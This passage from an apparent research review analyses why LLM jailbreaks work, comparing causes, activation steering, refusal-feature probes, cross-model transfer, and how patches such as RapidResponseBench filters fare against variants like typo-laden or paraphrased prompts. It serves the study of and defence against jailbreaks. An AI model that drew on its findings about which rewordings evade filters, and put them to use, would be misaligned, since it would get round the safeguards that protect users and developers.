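Telling the model which goal takes priority cut the success rate of attacks with altered questions by about nine-tenths. If encodings work because safety training doesn't cover them, this defence should help much less with encodings than with role play. The written analysis may explain the large drop, because it makes the model work out what the question means before answering. In that case, the defence did more than settle a conflict between goals, and its success is weak evidence about why the attacks originally worked.

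Zhang and colleagues' own explanation also combines the two causes. They argue that models learn to put safety first when a question is straightforward but fail to do so with unfamiliar prompts. On that view, competing objectives are a case of mismatched generalization, because the rule to put safety first fails to generalize.

### When the training data are secret

Checking whether a prompt is outside the safety training data requires access to that data, which companies rarely publish. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that many production pipelines for safety training are only partly observable. Researchers can avoid the problem by using open models with published data, or by fine-tuning a closed model on known examples, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did.

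Even someone with all the safety training data would need a measure of distance to diagnose mismatched generalization, because the diagnosis depends on whether a request falls outside that data. A request in Base64 is outside if one compares characters, but it may be inside if one compares meanings. The cause of failure therefore can't replace the other measures of distance.

In their past-tense study, Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite research in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages. A French translation shares far fewer words with an English request than a past-tense version does, yet the past-tense version is the one that got past the refusal training. They suggest that models represent a request similarly in different languages but must represent past and present differently. If so, the relevant distance is between the model's internal representations of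 the requests, and measuring distance in wording could give the wrong answer.

### Are two causes too few?

In the 2023 results, the failure an attack exploits only weakly predicts how well the attack works. On GPT-4, the listed attacks that exploit competing objectives alone have success rates from 22% to 75%, and those that exploit mismatched generalization alone have success rates from 9% to 44%.

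Knowing the cause of a jailbreak also doesn't tell a developer how broad a patch must be. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Of the four role-play prompts they took from JailbreakChat, three never worked on Claude and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. Claude even refused a harmless request inside these prompts. But refusal suppression and the ban on long words, which supposedly have the same cause, still worked on 16% and 25% of requests, respectively. The training had apparently taught Claude to resist role play without resolving the underlying conflict.

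*SafeWork-R1* (2025), a report on a safety-focused model, gives separate results for the two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. In single-message attacks, GPT-4o's share of harmless responses was about the same for both (90% and 88%). In longer conversations, it was 85% for competing objectives but only 40% for mismatched generalization. This difference looks important, but the conversations used only four attack methods, so one or two particularly strong ones could explain it. The developers also used their own automatic judge, which they say may miss some harmful content.

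In the single-message results, GPT-4o's overall average is 91%, higher than its figure for either cause. If every attack had one of the two causes, the average would fall between their figures. Either the 91% is a mistake or the average includes attacks that fit neither cause.

### What each cause predicts about patches

The two causes may need different fixes. For mismatched generalization, adding examples of the new kind of input should extend safety training to it. In the earlier calculation, training on Base64 requests until s reaches 1,000 would lower the success rate from 91% to 1%, the same as for a plain question. Developers would still have to test whether the training also covered ROT13.

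More examples may not be enough to fix competing objectives. To bring the opening phrase down to 1%, s would have to rise to 1,000,000, and an attacker might then find a phrase that has a stronger effect. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data won't remove the trade-off because it is part of the training objective. They suggest that a full solution may require building in human values from pretraining onwards.

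*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this pessimism. It studies prompts that break off partway, so that continuing the harmful text is the natural response. Safety training on three kinds of incomplete prompt made the model more vulnerable to most other kinds, and it helped more with complete prompts than with the incomplete ones it targeted. The paper attributes these results to a conflict between abrupt refusal and the model's tendency to continue a text coherently. But it also says that the model learned surface patterns instead of the underlying concept, which sounds more like mismatched generalization.

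Zhang and colleagues got more encouraging results when they fine-tuned Llama2-13B to refuse harmful requests and tested it on their 50 jailbreak prompts, most of which use role play or similar conflicts. After ordinary refusal training, the jailbreaks succeeded 56.8% of the time when the training data contained no jailbreaks and 20.3% when it did. Training the model to follow stated priorities reduced these figures to 34.0% and 6.6%. Training on example jailbreaks therefore helps a good deal even when the cause appears to be a conflict. But the training jailbreaks came from a collection that also supplied many of the test prompts, so although no prompt was in both sets, the results partly measure resistance to close variants of the training jailbreaks.

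Developers' updates have also had different effects on attacks with different supposed causes. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that past-tense questions and GCG strings each succeeded on 47% of requests, according to a Llama-3 judge. On the newer GPT-4o, past-tense questions succeeded on 65% and GCG strings on 1%. This difference could reflect the distinction between mismatched generalization and robustness, or just a difference between the two techniques. The GCG strings also came from Vicuna, so they may have transferred poorly to GPT-4o.

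To separate the effect of the cause from that of the technique, a study would need to test several techniques for each cause. Researchers could patch an open model against Base64 attacks, then test it on ROT13, on a non-encoding attack that also exploits mismatched generalization, and on a persona attack. If the cause matters beyond the technique, the patch should help more against the non-encoding attack than against the persona attack. The researchers would have to assign a cause to each attack before seeing the results, and repeat the test with a model patched against a persona attack instead.

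Researchers could test this more directly by changing one part of the simplified objective at a time. Increasing the reward for refusing, with the safety data fixed, should weaken attacks that rely on conflict but hardly affect inputs that safety training doesn't reach. If researchers instead kept the reward fixed and added new kinds of input to the safety data, attacks using those inputs should weaken, while attacks that rely on conflict should hardly change. If both changes affected an attack equally, that would be evidence against assigning it to either class. Results from combined attacks alone can't establish which failure is involved. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents them as support for mismatched generalization, but two pressures that are each too weak to overcome safety training could also succeed together on familiar kinds of input.

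A model's internal activity might provide further evidence. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A model that represents the request as harmful and answers anyway would fit competing objectives better, while one that never represents the harm would fit mismatched generalization. This evidence would be harder to interpret if, as *HARC* (2026) hypothesizes, some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the model represents the harm.

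## Do two jailbreaks have the same effect inside the model?

Anyone can download an open model, run two jailbreaks on it and compare how they change the numbers it computes along the way.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits a prompt into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers usually read the last token's activations, because only those can reflect the whole prompt.

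Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces such long lists to a few numbers that can be plotted. It finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two directions preserves more of their variation than any other two-dimensional projection.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts, say, that a jailbreak will succeed if the total is high enough. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the outcome, but not that the model uses it.

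To test whether the model uses a pattern in its activations, researchers have to change the activations. They can do this by adding or subtracting a list of numbers, called a steering vector, while the model runs. If the model starts refusing as a result, the vector affects refusal.

### Clusters of jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured the change that a jailbreak causes by subtracting the activations for a bare request from those for the same request inside the jailbreak:

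Δ = a(jailbreak) − a(bare request)

Wang and colleagues use the same idea when they subtract text embeddings. The jailbreak vector for that type is the average of Δ over many requests.

Ball and colleagues used four chat models (Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak. They took most of the types from Wei and colleagues, leaving out Base64 and ROT13, and added others, including requests in Italian, GCG strings and payload splitting, which cuts a request into pieces for the model to reassemble. For the main comparisons, they kept the 12 to 14 types that worked well on each model and read the activations at a middle layer.

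Prompts of the same type clustered on the PCA maps, even for GCG, whose strings differ from request to request. In the two Vicuna models, related types also lay close together. Refusal suppression was near a set of style rules, the AIM persona was near a prescribed villainous opening, and poems were near lists of unrelated writing tasks. This broader grouping was weaker in Qwen 14B and MPT 7B.

Clusters like these don't establish that jailbreaks work in the same way or in different ways. Suppose the model that refuses cooking questions had only three activations, for refusal, theatre and verse:

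| Prompt | Refusal | Theatre | Verse | Change from the bare question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Ship's cook | 1 | 3 | 0 | (−3, 3, 0) |
| French verse | 1 | 0 | 3 | (−3, 0, 3) |

Both templates lower refusal by 3, which is why they work. But PCA normally starts by subtracting the average of all the points, which removes anything they have in common. The map would then show only the contrast between theatre and verse, and the two templates would form separate clusters. Conversely, prompts can cluster because they share a style that has no effect on refusal. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters resemble a grouping by meaning, and that jailbreaks with different meanings could still trigger similar processes.

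### The steering test

To test for a shared process, Ball and colleagues subtracted the vector for one type of jailbreak while the model was answering successful jailbreaks of every type. In the cooking example, subtracting the ship's-cook change from the French-verse prompt gives (1, 0, 3) − (−3, 3, 0) = (4, −3, 3). This returns refusal to 4, although the French-verse prompt has nothing to do with ships or theatre.

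The test used 20 successful examples of each type, none of which had helped to build that type's vector. Success before steering was therefore 100%. These are some of the average success rates afterwards:

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| AIM persona | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Unrelated requests in a row | 1.9% | 13.9% | 0% | 2.1% |
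| Wikipedia article with a title | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| GCG | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Random vector of the same length | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

The averages include the vector's own jailbreak type, but that type makes up at most a twelfth of the examples. The random vector shows how much of the drop comes from disturbing the model. Some of the jailbreaks the random vector "prevented" were broken answers. On Qwen 14B, for instance, it cut AIM's success to 30% by making the model stop after a few words, while most jailbreak vectors made it refuse directly.

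A vector from a jailbreak that exploits one of Wei and colleagues' two causes of failure could also stop a jailbreak that exploits the other. On Vicuna 13B, for example, the refusal-suppression vector stopped a payload-splitting attack. Adding vectors to plain harmful requests, by contrast, led Vicuna 13B to give harmful answers in 34% to 83% of cases, compared with 3% for a random vector.

The subtraction test is better evidence of a shared process than the clusters are, because it involves changing the activations and observing the result. If two jailbreaks worked in unrelated ways, subtracting the vector of one shouldn't restore refusal in the other. But all the prompts in the test were successful jailbreaks, so the results don't show whether subtracting the same vectors would also make the model refuse harmless questions. If it did, the subtraction might be forcing a refusal instead of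 undoing the jailbreak's effect.

The number of families also depends on the cut-off. The cosine similarities between vectors were all positive and mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. A cut-off of 0.4 would put nearly all the types in one family, and a cut-off of 0.6 would leave most of them on their own. The two changes in the cooking example have a similarity of 0.5. Without the refusal component, they become (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), with a similarity of 0.

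### One refusal feature?

The strongest claim for a shared mechanism comes from Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They build on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. Yu and colleagues define the refusal feature at each layer as

r = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests,

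and calculate it from 500 requests of each kind. Their claim is that attacks get past safety training by suppressing this feature, so that a harmful request looks harmless to the rest of the model.

They tested four attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of human-written templates. For each attack, they calculated the average shift in activations from the bare requests to the successful prompts. In all three models, the shifts pointed against the refusal feature much more than chance would predict. They then reset the feature to its average value for the original harmful requests and left the rest of the activations unchanged, which disabled essentially all the attacks.

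Together, the two results are good evidence that these attacks work at least partly by lowering the refusal feature, but weaker evidence that the attacks belong to one family. Yu and colleagues measured the shift only in successful attacks, and at the point where the model is about to refuse or comply. Any attack that turns a refusal into an answer is likely to move the activations towards those for questions the model answers. If so, finding that two jailbreaks are close on this measure shows little more than that both succeeded.

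Some attacks may also have had small samples. In the later experiments, AutoDAN succeeded on only about 2% of requests to the original Llama-3-8B, which would leave eight prompts out of 400.

Yu and colleagues also used the feature for training. Their method, ReFAT, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal feature is often removed, so that the model has to learn other grounds for refusing. The training data need not include any jailbreaks. They compared it with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with two methods, CAT and LAT, that disturb the model's internal numbers in whatever way does most to produce harmful answers. On Llama-3-8B, the success rates were:

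| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Refusal feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% |

ReFAT more than halved the success rates of GCG and PAIR, as one would expect if both attacks depend on the refusal feature. But CAT and LAT reduced GCG's success rate slightly further, even though removing the feature still jailbroke the CAT model 36.5% of the time and the LAT model 45.0% of the time. A model can become harder to attack with GCG while still depending on a single feature, so the training results alone don't show that ReFAT works because of that feature.

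Yu and colleagues noticed that when GCG strings still succeeded against the ReFAT-trained Llama, they often did so by getting it to answer in another language or in colloquial English. They had calculated the refusal feature mostly from standard English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones. A single direction may therefore describe refusal well for familiar kinds of text but less well for other kinds, which is close to what Wei and colleagues mean by mismatched generalization.

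Ball and colleagues looked for a similar effect and got less consistent results. They measured how much each jailbreak reduced the similarity between the model's activations and a "harmfulness" direction. Most of the effective jailbreaks reduced it, although much less in MPT 7B than in Vicuna 13B, but larger reductions didn't reliably go with higher success rates. Poems were among the types with the largest reductions but succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, while a villainous-confidant persona succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen 14B with a fairly small reduction. This suggests that a jailbreak's success depends on more than how much it reduces this similarity.

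### Testing probes on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Yu and colleagues by including failed attempts. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from the prompt's activations whether an attempt would succeed. (The dataset has 10,800 attempts, 300 more than 35 × 300, so it probably includes the unmodified requests.) They used five open models: Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained linear probes and two non-linear kinds, which can detect combinations of features that a linear probe misses.

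When the training and test data contained the same attack methods, the probes were over 80% accurate on the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Half of the attempts in the data succeeded, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

Next, they took the ten most successful attacks and trained probes with one attack left out at a time. The probes often did worse than guessing on the attack left out. Average accuracy was typically under 70%, and only a few probes exceeded 80%. Accuracy was consistently higher for Ministral, but Kirch and colleagues describe it as a model without safety fine-tuning, so its results may reflect whether it could follow a prompt more than how an attack overcomes refusal.

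Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt. If all attacks succeeded by lowering the same easily detected feature, a probe trained on some of the attacks should have worked on the rest.

The probes may also have transferred poorly because they learned to identify which attack was used. Suppose one attack succeeds on 90% of requests and another on 10%, and a dataset contains equal numbers of both. A probe that only identifies the attack can be 90% accurate by always predicting success for the first and failure for the second. It could not predict whether a third attack would succeed, even if all three lowered the same refusal feature. Success rates in the study did vary widely. On Ministral, the median attack succeeded 26% of the time and the best over 90%. Training a separate probe on the successes and failures of each attack would remove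 this shortcut.

The results also rest on few successes per attack. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best attack succeeded on 14% of requests, or about 42 times. Kirch and colleagues say there may be universal features that their probes can't detect.

Kirch and colleagues used their probes to alter the models' activations on 100 plain harmful requests. The non-linear probes changed the models' compliance more than the linear ones did, which suggests that a single direction misses part of what makes jailbreaks work. But the probes were trained on many attacks together, so the test doesn't show that each attack has its own mechanism.

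Both sides can be partly right. Attacks may act on different features early on and still lower the same refusal feature just before the model answers. A steering vector that restores refusal would then act on the shared step, while a probe trained on particular attacks may pick up the earlier features. Researchers could test this by using the refusal feature itself as the probe. They would calculate it from plain harmful and harmless requests, then check whether its value separates successful attempts from failed ones within each attack method. If it did so for every method, with a similar threshold, the case for a common mechanism would be much stronger.

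### Harmful or merely unrefused?

Researchers also disagree about whether a model still represents a request as harmful when it is put in a jailbreak. *JBShield* (2025) reports that models represent "toxic concepts" in both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and that jailbreaks also activate "jailbreak concepts". Its detector, which flags a prompt only if it finds both kinds of concept, had an average accuracy of 95%. On this account, the model still represents the request as harmful, but something else in the prompt leads it to comply.

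*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) also places jailbreaks among harmful requests. On its PCA maps, different kinds of prompt overlap at layer 5, but by layer 15 the successful jailbreaks lie entirely in the region of harmful requests. Yu and colleagues' map of layer 16 in Llama-3-8B instead shows attacks moving prompts towards the harmless ones.

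Part of the conflict may come from how researchers calculate these directions. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the average difference between the two sets mixes harmfulness with refusal. If models represent the two separately, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports, a jailbreak could lower refusal without affecting harmfulness much. Its place on a map would then depend on whether the axes mainly reflect harmfulness or refusal. Harmless questions that a model wrongly refuses, and plain harmful requests that it answers, would help separate the two.

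*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) explains that JBShield uses one toxic direction for all attacks but a different jailbreak direction, read at its own layer, for each attack family. The defender therefore needs examples from each family (30 in the paper's tests). This design assumes that families have distinct signatures, which could be tested by checking how well one family's direction detects attacks from the others.

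Derya and Sunar built another detector that needs no jailbreak examples. It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. The detector then flags prompts whose numbers are unusual for both plain harmless and plain harmful requests, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of those by mistake. On Llama-3-8B, the only model they used, its accuracy on 50 prompts per attack was:

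| Attack | Detected |
|---|---|
| Base64, Zulu translation, DrAttack | 100% |
| GCG | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 72% |
| PAIR | 58% |

PAIR prompts, which read like natural prose, produce activations close to those for harmless requests. Many other jailbreaks produce activations unlike those for either plain harmful or plain harmless requests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an attack simply makes a harmful request look harmless. These unusual activations aren't necessarily similar to one another, because two prompts can differ from ordinary requests in opposite directions. We therefore can't conclude that two prompts belong to the same family just because one detector catches both.

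### From one model to another

Researchers can't directly compare activation vectors from different models. Each token's vector has 3,072 numbers in Gemma 7B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, and even when the lengths match, the same position can represent different things in each model. Researchers can compare only the patterns of distances, for example by checking whether two jailbreaks that are close in one model are also close in another.

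Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They passed 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and used the activations to find each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours. They measured the similarity of two models as the Jaccard similarity of their neighbour links, which is the number of shared links divided by the number of distinct links across both models.

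They also tested 33 jailbreak strategies, each on 313 harmful requests, and sampled ten answers per prompt from every model. For each pair of models, they measured how well a prompt's average strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No pair with very similar activations had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so a jailbreak can work on two models that organize prompts quite differently. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

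To test whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues fine-tuned one model on another's answers to harmless instructions only. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 14B on Gemma-2 27B's answers raised the similarity between the two from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that were strong on Qwen became more successful on Gemma. This supports a causal link, although fine-tuning may also have changed Qwen in other ways.

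Even in similar models, many of an instruction's neighbours differ. The similarity between two models was rarely above 0.5, the level at which they share about 67 of every 100 neighbours. At 0.28, they share about 44. If distances between jailbreaks vary across models as those between harmless instructions do, a jailbreak's nearest neighbours in one model will often not be its nearest neighbours in another. Angell and colleagues didn't measure distances between jailbreaks, and a prompt can succeed on two models for different reasons, so their transfer results don't show whether this is true.

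The four models in Ball and colleagues' study allow a more direct but still rough comparison. In each model, jailbreak vectors were similar to one another and steering worked across jailbreak types. The types that lay close together differed between models, and the groups were clearest in the two Vicuna models. The existence of a shared component therefore seems more consistent across models than the finer division into families.

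*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) used an "acceptance direction" calculated in Llama-2-7B to attack other models. The paper concludes that the direction doesn't transfer well, perhaps because models represent harmfulness differently, but its results are a bit more mixed. For GCG, using the direction slightly increased attack success on five of six other models but reduced it on GPT-3.5. For AutoDAN, it had no consistent effect.

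Distances can also change within a single model when its developer updates it. Yu and colleagues recalculated the refusal feature every four training steps because the activations kept shifting during fine-tuning. A distance measured before a patch may therefore be out of date afterwards, and researchers who want to explain what the patch did would need to measure the distance in both versions of the model.

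### Closed models

Outsiders can't read the activations of a closed model such as GPT-4 or Claude. They can measure distances in an open model instead, but Angell and colleagues' results suggest doing this only if the two models are similar. Calculating that similarity also requires activations from both models. Fine-tuning the open model on the closed model's answers might make them more similar. Angell and colleagues could confirm that the similarity had increased because both of their models were open. With a closed model, outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the same jailbreaks succeed on both.

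Developers can look inside their own models. Angell and colleagues cite work by Ameisen and colleagues that traced the mechanisms behind one jailbreak in Claude. A developer could apply Ball and colleagues' method to many jailbreaks and publish the resulting similarities without releasing the model.

Even then, the distances would describe only the model that writes the answer. Many closed systems also use a separate filter, like the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5. Two jailbreaks could have nearly identical effects on the main model while only one gets past the filter. To predict which prompts the filter will stop, a developer would have to measure distances inside the filter too.

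## Does a patch for one jailbreak stop its variants?

A developer who patches a jailbreak will want to know what else the patch stops. Whether it also stops a second jailbreak can serve as a measure of how close the two are, however much they differ in other ways.

### Patch transfer

Suppose a developer builds a patch from examples of jailbreak A and then tests jailbreak B. The patch transfer from A to B is

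T(A → B) = 1 − (B's success rate after the patch) / (B's success rate before it).

T is 1 if the patch stops B completely and 0 if it makes no difference. It is negative if B succeeds more often after the patch.

Suppose two jailbreaks each succeed 60% of the time against the model that refuses cooking questions. Jailbreak A asks the model to play a character, a different one each time, and jailbreak B always uses the ship's cook. A filter trained on examples of A learns to block requests to play a character, which cuts B's success rate from 0.60 to 0.06, so T(A → B) = 0.90. A filter trained on examples of B learns to detect ships and galleys. It stops only the quarter of A's successes that involve a sailor, so A's rate falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and T(B → A) = 0.25.

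Patch transfer is therefore asymmetric, whereas a distance must be symmetric. To sort jailbreaks into families by patch transfer, a researcher must first combine the numbers for the two directions. With a cut-off of 0.5, A and B count as variants of each other if the researcher uses the average (0.575), but not if they use the smaller value (0.25).

The measure is also unreliable when B rarely worked before the patch. If B's successes fall from two in a hundred attempts to one, T is 0.5 because of a single attempt. If B never worked, T is undefined.

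When the patch is a filter, T can be estimated from the share of attack prompts that the filter catches (its TPR). *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* calculates an attack's success rate against a filtered model as ASR × (1 − TPR). Dividing that by the original ASR and subtracting the result from 1 gives T = TPR. This assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch prompts that would have worked and prompts that would have failed. If it catches half of B's prompts, but only ones that would have failed anyway, T is 0, even though TPR is 0.5.

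### Different patches for the same jailbreak

T depends on the kind of patch as well as on the two jailbreaks. In fact, patches can differ greatly even on the jailbreak they were made for. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, compared several ways of patching the past-tense attack that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied. Their own method finds the parts of a model that are active when the attack succeeds, learns to rescale them, and then fine-tunes the model with this correction temporarily in place. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

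| Patch | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless requests refused | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 28.9% | 51% | 12.9% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38% | 33.2% | 49% | 15.0% |
| Fine-tuning, 5/95 mix | 21% | 50.8% | 47% | 38.8% |
| Fine-tuning, 30/70 mix | 3% | 80.3% | 0% | 98.5% |
| CB | 0% | 84.8% | 47% | 13.1% |
| ASGuard | 8% | 66.8% | 8% | 70.5% |

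The harmless requests come from a benchmark of questions that only look harmful. The mixes presumably give the percentages of refusals and ordinary conversations in the training data, as in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's study. For the same attack, CB, which changes how the model represents harmful content internally, has a T of 1.00 on Llama and 0.08 on Qwen.

In this table, the patches that stop the attack best also make the model refuse far more harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a T of 1 between any two jailbreaks, whether or not they were alike. Values of T are therefore comparable only if the patched models refuse harmless requests at similar rates.

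### One example of each strategy

The best-known test of how well patches stop variants is RapidResponseBench, from *Rapid Response*. It uses six attack strategies, each in an original form and in a variant that the researchers made and call "out-of-distribution". They ran every strategy on three non-overlapping sets of 100 harmful requests: one to collect examples for the defences, one to test the original form, and one to test the variant.

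The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind a filter model called Llama Guard 2 that checks the user's messages. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, expanded each observed jailbreak into many similar ones by describing its strategy and applying it to other harmful requests. The researchers call this proliferation, and made up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. They then tested five defences:

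| Defence | How it works | Results on variants |
|---|---|---|
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that match known jailbreaks, and any match blocks the prompt | Much worse than on the original forms |
| Embedding | A simple classifier sorts prompts by their embeddings | Much worse than on the original forms |
| Guard Few-shot | The filter model sees the five most similar known jailbreaks before it decides | Less deterioration |
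| Guard Fine-tuning | The researchers retrain the filter model on jailbreaks and harmless prompts | Less deterioration, and the lowest success rates overall |
| Defense Prompt | The system adds a reminder to the end of the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on the original forms |

After one example of each strategy, Guard Fine-tuning cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on the original forms and 93.6% on the variants. The variants therefore kept 6.4% of their earlier success rate, 16 times the 0.4% that the original forms kept. One variant could also have fallen much less than the average. If all six variants had started at the same success rate, five could have dropped to zero while the sixth fell by only 62%.

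Regex also cut the success rate on the original forms more than fifteenfold after one example, so testing only on those forms would have made it look competitive with Guard Fine-tuning. It did worse on the variants, probably because a pattern written to match one text can easily miss a rewritten one. The poor result for Embedding is consistent with Damianakis and Psounis's finding that embeddings of prompt injections mostly failed to group the same techniques across different sources.

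More proliferation also lowered the attacks' success rate. Across original forms and variants, the rate against Guard Fine-tuning fell from about 12% when the researchers only repeated the one observed example to about 1.3% with the full 1,000 attempts per strategy. Proliferation roughly halved the rate against Regex and Embedding. The same observed jailbreak can therefore lead to very different values of T, depending on how much effort goes into the patch.

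Guard Fine-tuning achieved its results without refusing much more often. The researchers set its threshold so that the system would refuse harmless prompts about as often as before, and refusals of prompts from the WildChat log rose only slightly. They note that this rise may have been small partly because the filter was trained on other WildChat prompts.

### How new were the variants?

The six variants differ in how far they depart from the original forms:

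| Strategy | Original form | Variant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps revising the prompt | Also translates words, inserts random characters and misspells sensitive words | Added techniques |
| ReNeLLM | Alters the request and hides it in a table or program for the model to complete | Hides it in a paragraph instead | New setting |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also prescribes an agreeable opening | Added technique |
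| Many-shot | Shows the model many examples of itself complying | Uses more examples | New setting |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Also encodes the user's messages in leetspeak or Base64 | Added technique |
| Cipher | Encodes the request with a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes | Uses Morse code | New setting |

Three of the variants only change a setting, so most of the taxonomies of technique would put them in the same class as the original. The many-shot variant is just a longer version of the same attack. Llama Guard 2 blocked all the many-shot prompts at first, so the researchers added a sentence to each example to mislead it. If the shorter and longer forms both contain that sentence, a defence that learns to recognize it will stop both.

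The other three variants add a technique, which seems like a harder test because combinations can work where the individual techniques mostly fail. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, combining techniques raised the success rate against one open model from 14.3% to 71.4%.

However, some of the additions weren't new to the defences. ReNeLLM's original form uses translation, inserted characters and misspelled sensitive words, the three alterations that define the PAIR variant. Crescendo's variant uses different encodings from Cipher's original form, but a filter trained on Cipher could have learned to flag encoded text in general.

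This matters because the researchers pooled the examples from all the strategies. According to the paper's appendix, they fine-tuned the filter on about 5,000 jailbreaks for GPT-4o and 6,000 for each of the other two models, or roughly 1,000 per strategy. GPT-4o had fewer because they left out many-shot attacks, which never succeeded on it. The Embedding classifier also used all the known jailbreaks together, and Regex blocked a prompt if it matched a pattern from any strategy. The researchers explicitly assume that a defence can't distinguish between classes of attack.

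The assumption is realistic, because a developer patching a deployed system would use every example available. But it means the 93.6% figure measures transfer from all the strategies together to each variant, rather than the average T from each strategy to its own variant. PAIR's variant might have done much better against a filter trained only on PAIR.

The benchmark also does not test defences against strategies they have never seen, since each variant belongs to a strategy in the training data. Its code is public, so other researchers could retrain the filter on five strategies and test it on the sixth. Comparing the result with the pooled version would show how much examples of a strategy help the filter stop it.

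The filter may also have learned to block a format rather than harmful requests. The appendix includes a generated cipher example meant to ask for hacking instructions, but it decodes to a muddled question about secure access to a network. A filter trained on such examples could learn to flag any encoded message. This would be hard to detect from the refusal rate on WildChat, because harmless users presumably rarely write in ASCII codes.

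### Rewording a patched jailbreak

RapidResponseBench tests defences that researchers built, but Shen and colleagues studied what looks like a real patch by testing three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. On average, their jailbreaks from large communities succeeded 68.5% of the time in the March version, 67.1% in June and 10.3% in November. The November version refused to answer 1 + 1 when the question came inside one of the blocked jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that recognizes jailbreak prompts.

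From March to November, the success rate fell by 85% for the large communities and by 75% for a sample of prompts from the smaller ones (from 64.4% to 16.2%). The safeguard also stopped many less popular jailbreaks, although three of them still succeeded more than 80% of the time. We can't calculate T from one community to another because OpenAI hasn't disclosed which examples, if any, it used.

Shen and colleagues then reworded the blocked jailbreaks. They translated them into Chinese and back, asked ChatGPT to paraphrase them using two different instructions, or introduced random typos into 1%, 5% or 10% of the words. *Do Anything Now* reports these success rates:

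| Change | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.477 |
| Translation and back | 0.344 | 0.600 |
| Paraphrase, first instruction | 0.376 | 0.687 |
| Paraphrase, second instruction | 0.359 | 0.714 |
| Typos in 1% of words | 0.269 | 0.517 |
| Typos in 5% of words | 0.388 | 0.778 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 0.279 | 0.857 |

The best success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.517 with typos in 1% of the words, to 0.778 with 5%, and to 0.857 with 10%. These variants are very close to the originals by edit distance. A 500-word jailbreak with 1% typos differs from the original in about five words, and the two would easily meet the cut-off of 0.5 in Shen and colleagues' own analysis.

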